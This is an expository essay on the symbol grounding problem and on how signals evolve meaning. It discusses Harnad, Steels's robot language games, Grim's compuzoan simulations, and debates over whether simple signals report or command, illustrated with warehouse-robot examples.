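Harnad bases his own proposal on the difference between discriminating and identifying. Discriminating means judging how alike two things are. To do this, a system can keep "iconic representations", analogue copies of the patterns that objects cast on its sensors, and measure how much they differ when one is laid over another. Identifying a horse means calling it a horse rather than a mule or a donkey, even when there is nothing to compare it with. Icons don't help much here because there are too many of them and they blend into one another. The system needs "categorical representations",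 which keep only the features that reliably separate members of a category from the things it might confuse with them. Harnad suggests that a neural network could learn these features from examples, with feedback about the right name.

Other words can then get their grounding by description:

"zebra" = "horse" & "stripes"

Someone who has learned to recognise horses and stripes could identify a zebra at first sight, having only read the definition.

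Harnad's proposal is mainly a version of the fixing claim, one of the three claims that make up the referential theory. The name "horse" refers to horses because a learned detector responds to horses. This also helps with the qua problem, such as whether a camera's label 17 stands for the crate or the floor under it. If the crate moves during training and keeps its label, the detector will learn to ignore the floor. But it can learn only the distinctions that its examples show, so a robot that had always seen crate 17 in the same place could not separate the crate from the floor.

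Harnad thinks meaning takes more than a detector with a name attached. If a network produces "horse" whenever a horse appears, he sees no reason to translate its output as "this is a horse", because the network has nothing that works like "this" or "is". He therefore requires that the symbols combine by rules that allow a systematic interpretation, and that the system can discriminate, identify and describe everything its symbols refer to. He concedes that meeting both requirements would not guarantee subjective meaning. A robot could also meet both and still not know what to do when another robot told it to move crate 17 into bay 4.

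### Robots that coin their own words

Luc Steels, who led a group of AI researchers in Brussels and Paris, thought that training a detector on human labels left too much of the work to humans. Steels (2008), in *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?*, points out that a robot called Shakey could already obey commands such as "go to the next room and approach the big pyramid" in the early 1970s, but its programmers had worked out which sensor readings counted as "big" or "pyramid". Later robots learned these links from examples. Steels admired this work, but people still chose the examples and took the words from an existing language. He wanted robots to invent both the categories and the words.

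His method was the language game, a name borrowed from Wittgenstein for a routine exchange between two agents in a shared setting. The simplest version is the naming game, in which a population agrees on names for individual objects. Loetzsch, in *Lexicon Formation in Autonomous Robots*, describes an exchange of this general kind between two humanoid robots with some toys in front of them, including a pink monkey. A round goes like this:

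1. The speaker picks an object that both robots can see.
2. It utters the word with the highest score for that object in its own memory. If it has none, it makes one up from random syllables, such as "wabado".
3. The hearer looks the word up in its own memory and points to an object.
4. The speaker confirms the choice or points to the right object. A hearer that didn't know the word can now store it.
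5. Both robots update their scores. After a success they raise the word's score and lower the scores of its competitors. After a failure they lower the word's score.

Suppose ten robots all know two names for crate 17, "wabado" and "bolima", and six of them prefer "wabado". If the speakers are chosen at random, six games in ten will use "wabado". One of the other four robots scores "bolima" at 0.6 and "wabado" at 0.5. When it hears "wabado" in a successful game, it raises that name's score by 0.1 and lowers the score of "bolima" by 0.1. Seven robots now prefer "wabado", so seven games in ten will use it. Chance can still favour "bolima" for a while, but a lead tends to grow until only one name is in use.

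All ten robots in this example understood one another from the start because each knew both names. Whether robots use the same word is therefore a separate measure from whether they communicate successfully. Steels's main score measures success, as the share of games in which the hearer points to the right object.

In the guessing game, the robots also have to create the categories. Two robots walk up to a table of colour samples. The speaker chooses a sample and looks for a category that covers it and none of the others. Each category is a region around a prototype colour. If no category fits, the speaker adds a new prototype and adjusts the region later. The speaker then says its word for the category, and the hearer points to the sample that fits its own category for that word. The game succeeds if this is the sample the speaker chose. The robots keep scores for categories as well as words,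 so categories that work in conversation become more alike across the population.

The robots' colour categories never become identical, and they don't need to. If colours lie on a scale from 0 to 100, "wabado" might cover 12 to 28 for robot A and 22 to 38 for robot B. When the samples are at 25, 60 and 90 and A chooses 25, B will point to the same sample. When the samples are at 18, 35 and 80 and A chooses 18, the game fails because B will point to 35. A then corrects B, and B can shift its region. In Steels's experiment with twenty agents, the success rate rose until nearly every game succeeded. Agents that sorted colours without talking about them also learned to tell the samples apart, but their categories varied much more from one agent to the next.

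Steels and Belpaeme, in *Coordinating Perceptually Grounded Categories through Language* (2005), give two practical reasons for wanting robots that can develop shared colour categories by communicating. Nobody can list in advance the colours a robot will encounter on a distant planet, and two cameras from the same factory never respond in quite the same way. Steels and Belpaeme accept that the robots' bodies and surroundings limit which categories are likely, and they built their models to find out how much communication adds.

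A guessing game succeeds exactly when the hearer picks out the object that the speaker had in mind, which is also the communication claim's criterion for success. The scoring is therefore closer to the referential theory than the games' name suggests, although Loetzsch opens his thesis with Wittgenstein's remark that the meaning of a word is its use in the language. The two robots can agree on the sample on the table and still apply the word to different ranges of colours, as A and B do, so the games support only a modest form of the claim, about which object the speaker means on one occasion.

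### Whether the problem was solved

In 2008 Steels declared the symbol grounding problem solved. The agents created their own categories, tied them to the world through their cameras and negotiated their own words. No human supplied the symbols or their meanings through programming or supervised learning. He offered the agents' rising success as an objective test. If they had failed to coordinate their words and categories, they would have done no better than chance, or 25% with four samples.

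The colour experiment succeeded, and it improved on learning from labelled examples because nobody told the robots where blue ends. But it seems to have reduced human help rather than eliminated it. One of Steels's complaints about supervised learning was that a human sets up the world for the robot, and the researchers did that here too. They chose the samples, and Steels notes that they could produce very fine distinctions among blues by presenting only blue samples. They also wrote the script of the game, including its cooperative aim and the use of pointing.

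Steels says that a distinction is meaningful when it matters to an agent, as colour does to someone sorting edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. The colours on the table mattered to the robots only because the guessing game's designers decided that a correct guess counts as winning. Harnad (2005) had already raised this objection to the colour experiments in *Language and the game of life*, arguing that animals learn categories from the consequences of getting them wrong, for example by eating the wrong mushroom. He adds that telling apart a few colours laid side by side is discrimination, whereas a real category name has to work for a thing seen on its own. Colour is also unusual because people are born with much of what they need to sort colours and can seldom replace a colour word with a description.

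Harnad's plainest objection is that if language were for showing someone which of several visible objects you have in mind, pointing would have been enough. The ten-bit message was about a crate that its receiver could not see, and a game in which both players look at the same table does not test that kind of reference. Harnad thinks the distinctive power of language is to teach a category by description when no example is present, as with the zebra. Colour words do not close the gap between picking out visible objects and describing absent ones, though Steels was aware of it, since he was by then working on grammar and on words for spatial perspective.

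Work by other roboticists also suggests that Steels's announcement was premature. Loetzsch found that the prevailing models of how a lexicon forms scale badly and cope poorly with what physical robots perceive, and he proposed a different model. In *Solutions and Open Challenges for the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2011), Cangelosi wrote that the step from labelling things to relating symbols to one another needed the most research. Harnad's equation for "zebra" depends on that step. Steels did show that machines can fix the referents of simple words among themselves, without a human teacher naming each one.

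### A turn signal and a cold cup of coffee

In *A Biosemiotic Framework for Artificial Autonomous Sign Users*, the Austrian AI researcher Erich Prem objected to the assumption, which he found throughout work on grounding, that the purpose of language is to inform others about a state of affairs. Most of the words researchers had grounded were for static objects or their features, and few were verbs. His counterexample, taken from Martin Heidegger, is a car's turn signal. It is unclear which external object the flashing light refers to, but drivers use it because they expect others to make room. Prem proposes that the meaning of a sign is the outcome its user anticipates from using it. A referentialist can answer that the light stands for the driver's plan to turn, just as "left" could report a plan to lift from the left, but this doesn't explain why drivers signal.

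Deb Roy, who built talking robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wanted a theory that covered both what he called referential meaning and functional meaning. In *Semiotic Schemas*, Roy (2005) gives the example of a customer who tells a waiter "This coffee is cold!" The words have referential meaning because they are about a certain cup of coffee and its temperature. They also have functional meaning because the customer is using them to get hot coffee. Roy regards a precise theory of the two together as a grand challenge, and concentrates on referential meaning.

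His theory starts with beliefs and treats the grounding of words as derivative. A robot's belief that a cup is on the table is grounded if it meets two conditions:

- the cup caused the belief, for instance through light reaching the robot's camera
- the belief supports predictions about what will happen to the robot if it acts on the cup in various ways

A robot that sees crate 17 in bay 4 should therefore expect to meet resistance if it drives there and closes its gripper. If the gripper closes on air, something is wrong with the belief. The second condition gives the robot a way to check its beliefs that a photograph in a database does not provide.

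Roy represents such beliefs as schemas, which are networks of linked elements. Some links connect to sensors or motors, and others serve attention, categorisation, inference and prediction. The robot forms the same kind of representation in the schema when it sees a fly as when it hears "There is a fly here". Hearing "Swat that fly!" gives it a goal that guides its planning. Werner similarly separates an agent's information from its intentions, but Roy also tries to explain how the information reaches the agent through its body.

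Roy also requires that an agent's basic cycle of perceiving and acting work without another agent in between, such as a person who interprets the camera images. His robots appear to meet this standard for things within reach, and one uses vision and touch to carry out spoken requests to handle objects. Roy acknowledges that people designed much of the schemas' structure by hand and used machine learning only to set parameters where standard methods easily applied. This doesn't break his rule, which excludes other agents from the cycle only once the robot is running.

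Under this rule, if A tells B that there is a cup on the table, B's belief is not directly grounded until B can check it. The same is true of every belief that a warehouse robot gets from a ten-bit message. Roy accepts this because he requires only that some of an agent's beliefs be grounded directly and that the others build on them. The requirement of direct grounding therefore applies to the robot's map and to how the robot updates it. Beliefs from messages can then build on the map, much as Putnam's speakers rely on the few who can tell gold from an imitation.

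### Meanings that no designer put in

In *A Praxical Solution of the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2007), the philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi set a stricter standard, a "zero semantic commitment". The agent may start with sensors, motors and algorithms but not with any meanings, and nobody who already understands the symbols may supply their meanings from outside. They judged that eight earlier strategies had all failed this test, and that the ability to form representations was the hardest thing to obtain without violating it.

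Their solution, action-based semantics, leaves representation to a later stage. When a robot acts, it enters an internal state, and that state becomes the first meaning of a symbol. Their imaginary robot, FOTOC, moves around a laboratory with light sensors on its sides and consists of two machines. The first interacts with the environment, and enters one state when the robot turns left, another when it detects a dark place and a third when it detects a light one. The second works only on the first machine's states and attaches symbols to them. It can do this without a concept of darkness, because the same state recurs in every dark place.

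The purpose of the action does not matter at this stage. A symbol becomes linked to the state that turning left produces, whether FOTOC turned to avoid an obstacle, at random or by mistake. Taddeo and Floridi use this to distinguish their view from Wittgenstein's. In his builders' game, "slab" gets its meaning from a practice that the builder and his assistant share and from what the builder wants the assistant to do. Taddeo and Floridi object that such a practice presupposes agents who can already communicate, so a use theory would break their condition. Steels's games cast doubt on this objection, because his robots began with no shared words and developed a shared practice by playing.

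Whether action-based semantics meets its own condition depends on what counts as a meaning. Suppose a light sensor gives readings from 0 to 100, and a designer makes the first machine switch from "dark" to "light" at 30. If the designer had chosen 60, a reading of 45 would count as "dark" instead of "light". Taddeo and Floridi hold that similarities of this sort belong to the hardware, like those among sunflowers turning to the sun, and carry no semantic commitment. That is reasonable for sunflowers, which evolved without anyone having meanings in mind, but harder to accept for a threshold that an engineer chose so that her robot could find dark places. They also describe an evolutionary scenario in which the agents develop their semantic abilities themselves, and the proposal seems to need it.

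Even if the robot's first meanings come from nobody else, they cannot do much of what a theory of reference is for. If a symbol's meaning is the internal state that goes with darkness, then putting a bag over FOTOC's sensors in a bright room will produce that state, and the symbol will apply just as well as it does in the dark. Birch made a similar objection to Skyrms's signals, that they could never be false. The theory also still treats symbols as names for actions, by way of internal states, but the things named are inside the robot, where a second robot cannot inspect them. Taddeo and Floridi introduce communication and a shared semantics only afterwards, in a population of such agents, and a message about the world would have to get its content at that stage.

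### 4,096 creatures that cannot move

A group led by the philosopher Patrick Grim simulated a population of creatures called compuzoans (Grim, Kokalis and colleagues, 2004, *Making Meaning Happen*), which stay in place like coral on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Opposite edges of the grid join up, so every creature has eight neighbours. Food sources and predators wander at random across the grid. A creature gains a point if a food source lands on it while its mouth is open, and the food source moves on undiminished. A creature loses a point if a predator lands on it while it is not hiding. Creatures cannot see food, predators or what happens to their neighbours. Each can make two sounds, s1 and s2, which only it and its neighbours can hear.

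In the basic model, four entries make up a creature's strategy:

| Entry | Options |
|---|---|
| when fed | silence, s1 or s2 |
| when hurt | silence, s1 or s2 |
| on hearing s1 | open mouth, hide or choose at random |
| on hearing s2 | open mouth, hide or choose at random |

Each of the four entries has three options, so there are 3⁴ = 81 strategies. A creature that hears nothing opens its mouth or hides at random, and one that hears both sounds picks one at random and responds to it.

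Only two of the 81 strategies are what Grim and colleagues call perfect communicators. One makes sound s1 when fed and s2 when hurt, and it opens its mouth when it hears s1 and hides when it hears s2. The other swaps the two sounds. In a community of perfect communicators that share a strategy, when a creature is fed, it makes its sound and all its neighbours open their mouths. Wherever the food drifts next, a creature there has its mouth open, is fed and calls in turn. Warnings work less well. When a creature is hurt and calls, its neighbours hide, so the predator hurts nobody on the next round. Nobody calls on that round, so the predator's next move comes without warning. Grim and colleagues therefore used 100 predators and only 50 food sources.

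The rules make it possible to estimate what the signals are worth. Consider one food source or one predator in a large community that shares a single strategy, and ignore the few creatures that hear both sounds or meet a predator with their mouths open. In a silent community, everything is a coin toss. Among perfect communicators, the food source feeds someone every round once the chain has started. A predator always misses on the round after a hit and otherwise hits half the time, which works out at one round in three. The table also includes a community that makes the right sounds but responds to each in the wrong way, hiding at the food call and opening its mouth at the alarm:

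| Community | Food source feeds someone | Predator hurts someone | Total points per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 1/2 of rounds | 1/2 of rounds | −25 |
| Perfect communicators | every round | 1/3 of rounds | about +17 |
| Right sounds, wrong responses | 1/3 of rounds | every round | about −83 |

The total is for the whole grid, with 50 food sources and 100 predators, and leaves out any cost of acting or making sounds.

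Grim and colleagues scattered the 81 strategies at random over the 4,096 creatures. After every 100 rounds, each creature compared its score with those of its eight neighbours and, if any had done better, copied the whole strategy of the best one. On average, about 51 creatures started with each strategy, and only about five of those had a neighbour with the same strategy. Perfect communicators therefore began as a few tiny clusters among creatures that mostly ignored or misread them. They spread from these clusters until the two kinds of perfect communicator occupied the entire grid, with a shifting border between them. Grim and colleagues describe this outcome as "quite nearly inevitable".

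Perfect communicators also emerged when creatures did not copy a neighbour's whole strategy. In another version, each creature crossed its strategy with that of its best neighbour, and the grid began with only six strategies, none close to perfect communication. In one run of this version, lasting 5,500 generations, one kind of perfect communicator eventually displaced the other. In the most elaborate version, each creature was a small neural network with about 65,000 possible behaviours, and it trained briefly on its best neighbour's behaviour. A typical run reached the same two strategies within 300 generations.

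The outcome is surprising because the creatures are not rewarded for communicating. A caller's food source moves on to feed another creature, so a selfish creature might do best by listening and keeping quiet, a puzzle the computer scientist John Batali had raised in 1995. In Grim's grid, a creature that listens without calling benefits from neighbours who call, but when its neighbours copy it, the calls stop and they all go back to coin tosses. Callers surrounded by callers keep one another fed. This result depends on creatures interacting with and imitating only those next to them. Grim, Wardach and Beltrani (2006) say in *Location, Location, Location* that most models of communication still neglected this feature.

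The simulation answers one of Harnad's objections to the colour game, since a creature that misreads a call loses food or gets hurt. Other objections still apply, since the creatures didn't have to learn any categories: the programmers gave them separate states for being fed and being hurt. They also have no sensors, and there is no physical world for the sounds to connect to.

### Matching maps or coordinating behaviour

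Grim and colleagues present their work as a contribution to the use theory of meaning, and argue that most other modellers have assumed a different theory. They infer this from how those modellers measure success. If a modeller counts two agents as communicating when their tables of signals and situations match, Grim and colleagues take this as a sure sign that the modeller thinks of meaning as a relation between a signal and an object. They find a more or less explicit referential theory in the simulations of Bruce MacLennan and several others, and an "ideational" theory, on which communication succeeds when internal representations match, in those of a further group that includes the biologist Martin Nowak. Grim and colleagues would measure communication by functional coordination alone.

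MacLennan's 1991 simulation was close to Lewis's signalling game. Each creature was in a situation that the others could not observe, and could place a symbol where they could read it. If another creature responded with the action that matched the sender's situation, both scored, and a genetic algorithm bred from the successful creatures. Grim and colleagues object that rewarding both creatures for each successful exchange assumes that the sender has a reason to communicate, when that needs explaining. In later work with Gordon Burghardt, MacLennan kept the shared reward but restricted his conclusions to cooperative tasks, such as bringing down a large animal.

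The two ways of scoring give different results for the community with the right sounds and the wrong responses. Every member makes s1 when fed and s2 when hurt, so their tables of signals and situations are identical, and an observer could learn from any call exactly what had happened to the caller. A score based only on those tables would be perfect, even though the creatures lose about 83 points a round, far more than if they had all kept silent. Mutual information had the same flaw in the case of the swapped fire and water signals.

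A referentialist can improve the score by including the receiver's half of the exchange. On this account, the creatures do badly because callers use s1 for food while hearers take it for danger. But the only evidence that a hearer takes s1 for danger is that it hides, and hiding counts as a mistake only because opening its mouth would have earned a point. So nobody can fill in the improved table without knowing the payoffs. This favours Grim's way of measuring communication, at least for creatures whose only responses are acts.

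It is weaker support for the charge about theories of meaning. A table of which signal goes with which situation may be just a convenient record of use, and a modeller can keep one without believing that the meaning of a signal is its referent. The neural networks don't settle the matter either. Grim and colleagues point out that two networks can behave identically although their internal weights differ, even in their proportions, so someone who inspected the weights would not find the same meaning in both. That is a problem for anyone whose theory requires matching internal representations, but not for a referentialist, because s1 still goes with food in every network that has learned the code, whatever its weights are.

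Grim and colleagues acknowledge that their creatures are blips on a screen that don't literally mean anything. They present the model only as an existence proof that simple signalling can arise among selfish agents. Even in a grid full of perfect communicators, Grim and colleagues see no reason to prefer "There's food here" to "Open your mouth" as the meaning of the signal s1.

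## Whether a simple signal reports or commands

David Lewis noticed in *Convention* that a simple signal can be read as either a report or an order, and Huttegger (2007) takes up his approach in *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives*. Lewis distinguished a signal-that, with which the sender tells the receiver how things are, from a signal-to, with which the sender tells the receiver what to do. Later writers call these indicative and imperative signals. Lewis's test is who has to deliberate. A signal is indicative if the sender passes on what it sees and the receiver must work out what to do, and imperative if the sender must work out the best act and the receiver should just carry it out. If both descriptions fit, the signal is neutral.

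In the game with two bays, the scout's red light is neutral between reporting and commanding, because each state has one right act and neither robot has anything to work out. Under the content claim, the light could therefore refer equally well to the crate being in bay 1 or to the carrier driving there.

Animal signals may be easier to classify. Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for different predators. When they hear the leopard call, they usually run up a tree immediately, whereas when they hear the snake call, they stand on their hind legs and look around. Huttegger suggests that the leopard call is imperative, because the caller has assessed the situation and the others must react fast, and that the snake call is indicative, because the hearers still have to decide what to do. A referentialist could translate both calls as reports, "leopard" and "snake", and explain the different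 responses by the different dangers. This translation fits the behaviour just as well, so we need some further reason to choose between the two readings.

### One call with two contents

The philosopher Ruth Millikan (1995) proposes in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that the simplest signals describe and direct at the same time, so there is often no need to choose between the two. She named these signals after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. Her clearest example is the call a hen makes when it finds food.

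In her account, the proper function of a type of thing is roughly what it has done that explains why it keeps being reproduced. A representation is directive if its proper function is to guide its users towards bringing about what it represents. It is descriptive if its users' response can work as designed only when the represented condition holds. The hen's call meets both definitions. It has lasted because it brings chicks to food, and coming when called feeds them only if there is food there. So the call means both "here's food now" and "come here now and eat!"

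The hen's call has two different contents, one about food and the other about what the chicks should do. This is a problem for referentialists, who divide an utterance into content and force, because the call has no single content that the hen both asserts and orders. Millikan concludes that there is no content without a mood, such as the indicative or the imperative, and that we abstract content from a signal's whole function. On this view, we can't first find out what the call refers to and then ask what the hen is using it for.

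The call is a single message that both reports and commands, not a report and an order joined by "and". A chick that received two separate messages would have to form the belief that there is food over there, recall that it wants to eat, and infer that it should go. Millikan thinks it reasonable to assume that chicks skip these steps and that the call leads directly to action. An animal needs a more advanced mind to store facts it has no immediate use for, or goals it does not yet know how to reach. So signals that both report and command are the basic case, and pure reports and pure orders came later.

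A signal can be double, both reporting and commanding, even if its receiver has a map. There is evidence that the honeybee's dance first makes other bees mark the nectar's position on an inner map. But if a bee uses such a mark only to fly to the nectar, Millikan counts both the mark and the dance as double. By the same reasoning, "crate 17 is in bay 4" is double for a robot that always responds by driving to bay 4. It is a pure report for a robot that can also use the record to count stock or plan a route around the crate.

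Some of Millikan's human examples resemble the message "left", which two robots used to coordinate lifting a crate. When the chair of a meeting announces "The meeting will now come to order", each person forms an intention about their own behaviour and an expectation about everyone else's. Millikan suspects that intentions also have two functions, since a person's representation of what she is going to do both guides her action and lets her plan around it. On her theory, "left" would be both a report of A's plan and an order to B, so there would be no need to choose between the two readings.

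William Harms has developed Millikan's theory using game theory. He argues that simple signals have what he calls primitive content. Huttegger explains that a signal has such content if it both tracks the environment and motivates behaviour. On this view, the leopard call refers to the pair ⟨leopard, climb⟩, and the scout's red light to the pair ⟨w1, a1⟩. Harms does not expect such signals to have exact translations, because human sentences generally either report or command. A referentialist could accept these pairs as unusual referents, but the two halves can go wrong separately, since the monkeys may climb when there is no leopard, or stay on the ground when there is one. Even if we know what the call refers to, we therefore still need two standards for judging it, one for the caller and one for the hearers.

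### Whether every representation would be double

Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, argues that the idea spreads much further than Millikan intended. She belongs to a group of philosophers who explain what a representation is about by the functions of the systems that produce and use it, an approach known as teleosemantics. In outline, the argument is:

1. Any representation has a user whose function is to produce certain effects.
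2. Some condition in the world explains how those effects have succeeded in the past. The representation describes that condition.
3. The representation is supposed to make the user produce those effects. If this is enough for it to direct the user, the representation also has directive content.
4. So every representation describes and directs, and could not do otherwise.

If Artiga is right, even a belief that there is an umbrella in the cupboard is partly a command. The conclusion also removes what he takes to be the main reason for believing in double signals, that they might explain how pure orders arose. If pure orders are impossible, their origin needs no explanation, and a simpler theory on which basic signals only describe would do just as well.

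Artiga uses beavers to answer the objection that a signal directs its receivers only if it is tied to a particular response. Beavers warn one another of danger by slapping the water with their tails. When they hear the splash, some beavers might hide, others might run away, attack or guard the burrow, and a few might stop to think. The splash would still mean that there is danger, because danger is what made all these responses useful. But we can work out this meaning only by knowing which responses the splash is supposed to produce, so the third step of the argument applies to the whole set of responses.

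The argument is weakest for signals that allow many responses. A beaver that hears a splash may hide, attack or think about what to do, so the splash hardly gives it an instruction. If "do something suitable" counted as an instruction, any useful report would be an order. Artiga allows that signals with many possible responses may have less definite directive content. The argument might therefore show only that signals direct their receivers to different degrees, from the leopard call, which does so strongly, to the snake call, which hardly does so at all.

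Millikan rejects the conclusion and thinks it rests on misunderstandings of her theory. Her 1995 definition does seem narrower than the third step, because it requires a directive representation to guide its users towards an outcome that it represents. A belief about an umbrella can help someone stay dry or work out whether Susan has returned the umbrella, but the belief does not obviously represent either outcome.

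One could also accept the argument and conclude that the theory of content is at fault. The best reason to believe in double signals may be that they explain how simple organisms fit their behaviour to their surroundings without making inferences. That reason doesn't depend on teleosemantics, so if teleosemantics makes every representation double, teleosemantics should change. But this defence works much better for hens than for people at a meeting, because people can infer what to do.

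Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, offers a stricter account of directing, intended for states inside an organism or other system. Ward calls a state a trigger if it reliably causes one specific behaviour. For example, the firing of a nerve cell in the spinal cord causes a muscle to contract but does not represent a command to contract. A directive state is a representation only if it can contribute to the same outcome through different behaviours. The intention to get the last ingredient for dinner meets this condition because it might lead someone to go to a shop, a neighbour or the garden. The state must also make a specific contribution to the outcome, so brain states that keep us balanced do not represent throwing a ball, even though they help us to do it.

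This test would block the third step of Artiga's argument, because being supposed to have an effect would no longer be enough. Ward allows for states that both describe and direct. But the simplest of Millikan's signals may fail the test, because a signal wired to a single response looks like a trigger.

Extending the test from inner states to messages gives sensible results for robots. A code that only makes a gripper close is a trigger. "Put crate 17 in bay 4" is an order if the receiving robot will take another aisle when the usual one is blocked. Animals are harder to judge. Chicks reach the hen by different routes, but whether these count as different behaviours depends on how finely we describe them, and Ward allows the level of detail to vary from case to case. One could at least test the leopard call. If monkeys with no tree nearby hid in a thicket, the call would seem to direct them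 to safety. If they always ran for a tree, however distant, it would look more like a trigger.

### Who does the thinking

Huttegger turned Lewis's test into a signalling game. Deliberation here means any information processing that leads to an output, so a cell could do it. Deliberating must have consequences, for example because it takes time.

Suppose that in state w1 a shelf is about to fall on the carrier robot. The scout should work out which way the carrier ought to move, and the carrier should move without stopping to think. In state w2 a crate has to be somewhere else by the evening. The scout should simply pass this on, and the carrier, which knows its own battery level and its other jobs, should work out how to do it. The robots each earn one point if they get everything in the row right, and otherwise nothing:

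| State | Scout | Carrier | Right act |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1: shelf falling | deliberates | does not deliberate | a1 |
| w2: crate to move | does not deliberate | deliberates | a2 |

In each state the scout chooses whether to deliberate and which of two signals to send. That gives it 4 × 4 = 16 possible rules, and the carrier also has 16. Of the 256 combinations, 54 are equilibria, in which neither robot can gain by changing its rule alone. Only two of these are strict, meaning that any such change would leave the robot worse off. They are the two in which the signals distinguish the states and the right robot deliberates each time. All of Huttegger's simulated populations evolved into one or the other, and he proved that almost all starting mixtures do so if the two states are equally likely. In both equilibria, the signal for the falling shelf is imperative and the signal for the crate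 is indicative.

The payoffs more or less guarantee this result, so Huttegger also tried a version in which the robots earn half a point if they choose the right act but swap roles, with the carrier deliberating about the shelf or the scout about the crate. This adds four stable arrangements in which one robot always deliberates and the other never does, for an average of (1 + ½)/2 = ¾ of a point. About 80% of populations still reached one of the two best arrangements, and about 5% reached each of the other four. In those four, either every signal is a report or every signal is an order. So a warning about the shelf may be an order in one population and a report in another, although the shelf and the right response are the same.

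The test neatly accounts for the alarm calls of the California ground squirrel, which seems to have one call for hawks and another for predators on the ground. Observers found that squirrels sometimes give the hawk call for a ground predator that is already close, and the ground-predator call for a hawk that is still far away, so the calls are unreliable as names for two kinds of predator. Huttegger suggests treating the hawk call as an imperative for emergencies and the other as an indicative for dangers that leave time to decide. A referentialist can instead say that the calls refer to near and distant predators, which fits the observations just as well. But the only reason to divide predators this way is that distance affects how quickly the squirrels must respond.

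Huttegger finds an imperative reading harder to avoid for the drumming of Brutus, the leading male of a chimpanzee group in the Taï national park. When he drummed on one tree and then on another, the group set off in the direction between the two. When he drummed twice on the same tree, the group rested for about an hour. When he combined the signals, drumming twice on one tree and once on a second, the group rested briefly before taking the new direction. As with the robot's "left", one could take the drumming as a report of his plans, but Huttegger thinks a purely indicative interpretation would be rather complicated.

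*Marking Indicatives and Imperatives* (Chen 2025) reports the linguist Michael Franke's objection that deliberation is an odd thing to look for, since linguists studying an unfamiliar language don't identify imperatives by finding out whether the speaker or hearer deliberated. This seems right for human sentences. "Close the door" is an imperative even if the speaker blurts it out and the hearer spends a minute deciding whether to obey. The objection is weaker for squirrels, which have no grammar to examine, and Chen points out that Huttegger had animal signals in mind too.

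Franke's *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning* (2012) recommends the criteria linguists use to compare clause types across languages. It offers two models, one based on what signals denote and the other on their practical effect. Franke argues that norms have to evolve along with meanings in the second model, because a model without norms leaves out what it is to give someone a directive. Munindar Singh made a similar point about software agents when he defined a request by the commitment it creates.

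### One scout and two carriers

Kevin Zollman had a different objection to Huttegger's game. In its best arrangements, each signal carries one bit about the state and one about the act, as the light does in the game with two bays. Zollman thought that an indicative should carry complete information about the state but not about the act, and that an imperative should do the reverse. In 2011 he proposed a game with one sender and two receivers, who have to do different things.

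Suppose one carrier handles glassware and the other furniture. In state w1 the glassware is in bay 1 and the furniture in bay 2, and in w2 they are swapped. The two states are equally likely. Act a1 is driving to bay 1 and a2 is driving to bay 2. In w1 the robots succeed if the glassware carrier does a1 and the furniture carrier does a2, and in w2 they succeed if the carriers do the reverse. (Chen's summary of the game gives the same pair of acts for both states, but the equilibria it describes work only if the reversed pair succeeds in w2.) The scout can show each carrier a red or a blue light.

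There are two ways to succeed every time. The scout can show both carriers the same light, red in w1 and blue in w2. The glassware carrier responds to red by driving to bay 1, and the furniture carrier by driving to bay 2. For someone who sees a red light without knowing which carrier it is for:

state: P(w1 | red) = 1, so red carries log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit

act: P(a1 | red) = 0.5, so red carries log₂(0.5/0.5) = 0 bits

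Red therefore means that the glassware is in bay 1. Alternatively, the scout can show the carriers different lights, and both carriers can drive to bay 1 on red and bay 2 on blue. The scout then shows red to the glassware carrier in w1 and to the furniture carrier in w2:

state: P(w1 | red) = 0.5, so red carries 0 bits

act: P(a1 | red) = 1, so red carries 1 bit

Now red is an order to drive to bay 1. The game produces exactly the difference that Zollman wanted, but only if we average over the two carriers. Each carrier knows which one it is. When the lights are different, the glassware carrier sees red only in w1, so it could infer the state from the light. When they are the same, anyone who knows that the light is for the glassware carrier can predict where it will drive. The figures for red are:

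| | State, carrier unknown | Act, carrier unknown | State, carrier known | Act, carrier known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same light for both | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Different lights | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |

A receiver that knows its own role gets the same information from a report as from an order. The two arrangements differ in which agent must know the roles. A scout that sends reports can broadcast one message to everybody, but each carrier must know which goods it handles. If the scout gives orders instead, the carriers can be identical, but the scout must know their jobs and address them separately. Choosing between these is a practical matter for an engineer, and it is close to Lewis's question about who has to work out what to do.

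The two tests can disagree about the same signal. Suppose that on hearing the leopard call, vervets on the ground ran up a tree while those already in a tree stayed where they were. The call would be imperative by Huttegger's test, since the monkeys would respond without deliberating. By Zollman's test it would be closer to an indicative, because it would be better evidence of the predator than of what any given monkey would do.

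### A part of the signal that marks the mood

The grammar of "Close the door" shows that it is an order, and many but not all languages have special forms for imperatives. Chen points out that neither Huttegger's game nor Zollman's could produce anything similar, because each signal is a single unit with no part that could mark its mood. Each of Zollman's arrangements also contains only reports or only orders.

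Chen's Marked Signaling Game gives each message two parts. In the warehouse version, each crate has a label that is numbered 1 or 2 and is either plain or striped. A crate with a plain label goes to the bay with that number. If the label is striped, the carrier checks a notice by the bays. A green notice means the crate goes to the bay on the label, and a yellow notice means it goes to the other bay. Only the scout can see the label, and only the carrier can see the notice. The scout sends a red or blue light together with a high or low tone.

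Here are the right bays, followed by two of the codes that always succeed:

| Label | Bay if notice is green | Bay if notice is yellow | Tracking code | Cross-cutting code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain 1 | 1 | 1 | red, high | red, high |
| plain 2 | 2 | 2 | red, low | red, low |
| striped 1 | 1 | 2 | blue, high | blue, low |
| striped 2 | 2 | 1 | blue, low | blue, high |

In the tracking code, the color gives the label's pattern (red for plain, blue for striped) and the tone gives its number (high for 1, low for 2). Chen suggests reading red as an imperative marker, because a carrier that receives it can act immediately, and blue as an indicative marker, because the carrier then knows the number but must still look at the notice. On this reading, "red, high" and "blue, high" have the same content but differ in mood.

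Chen concedes that someone could reasonably call all these messages indicative, since red might just mean that the label is plain. The imperative reading is also doubtful because the two messages share the number on the label, which is already there and which the carrier does nothing to change. "Close the door" and "The door is closed" share a state of affairs that the hearer of the order is supposed to bring about. The game therefore has a marker for whether the receiver needs to look further, which is Lewis's distinction again, but it doesn't reproduce the difference in direction of fit between a report and an order.

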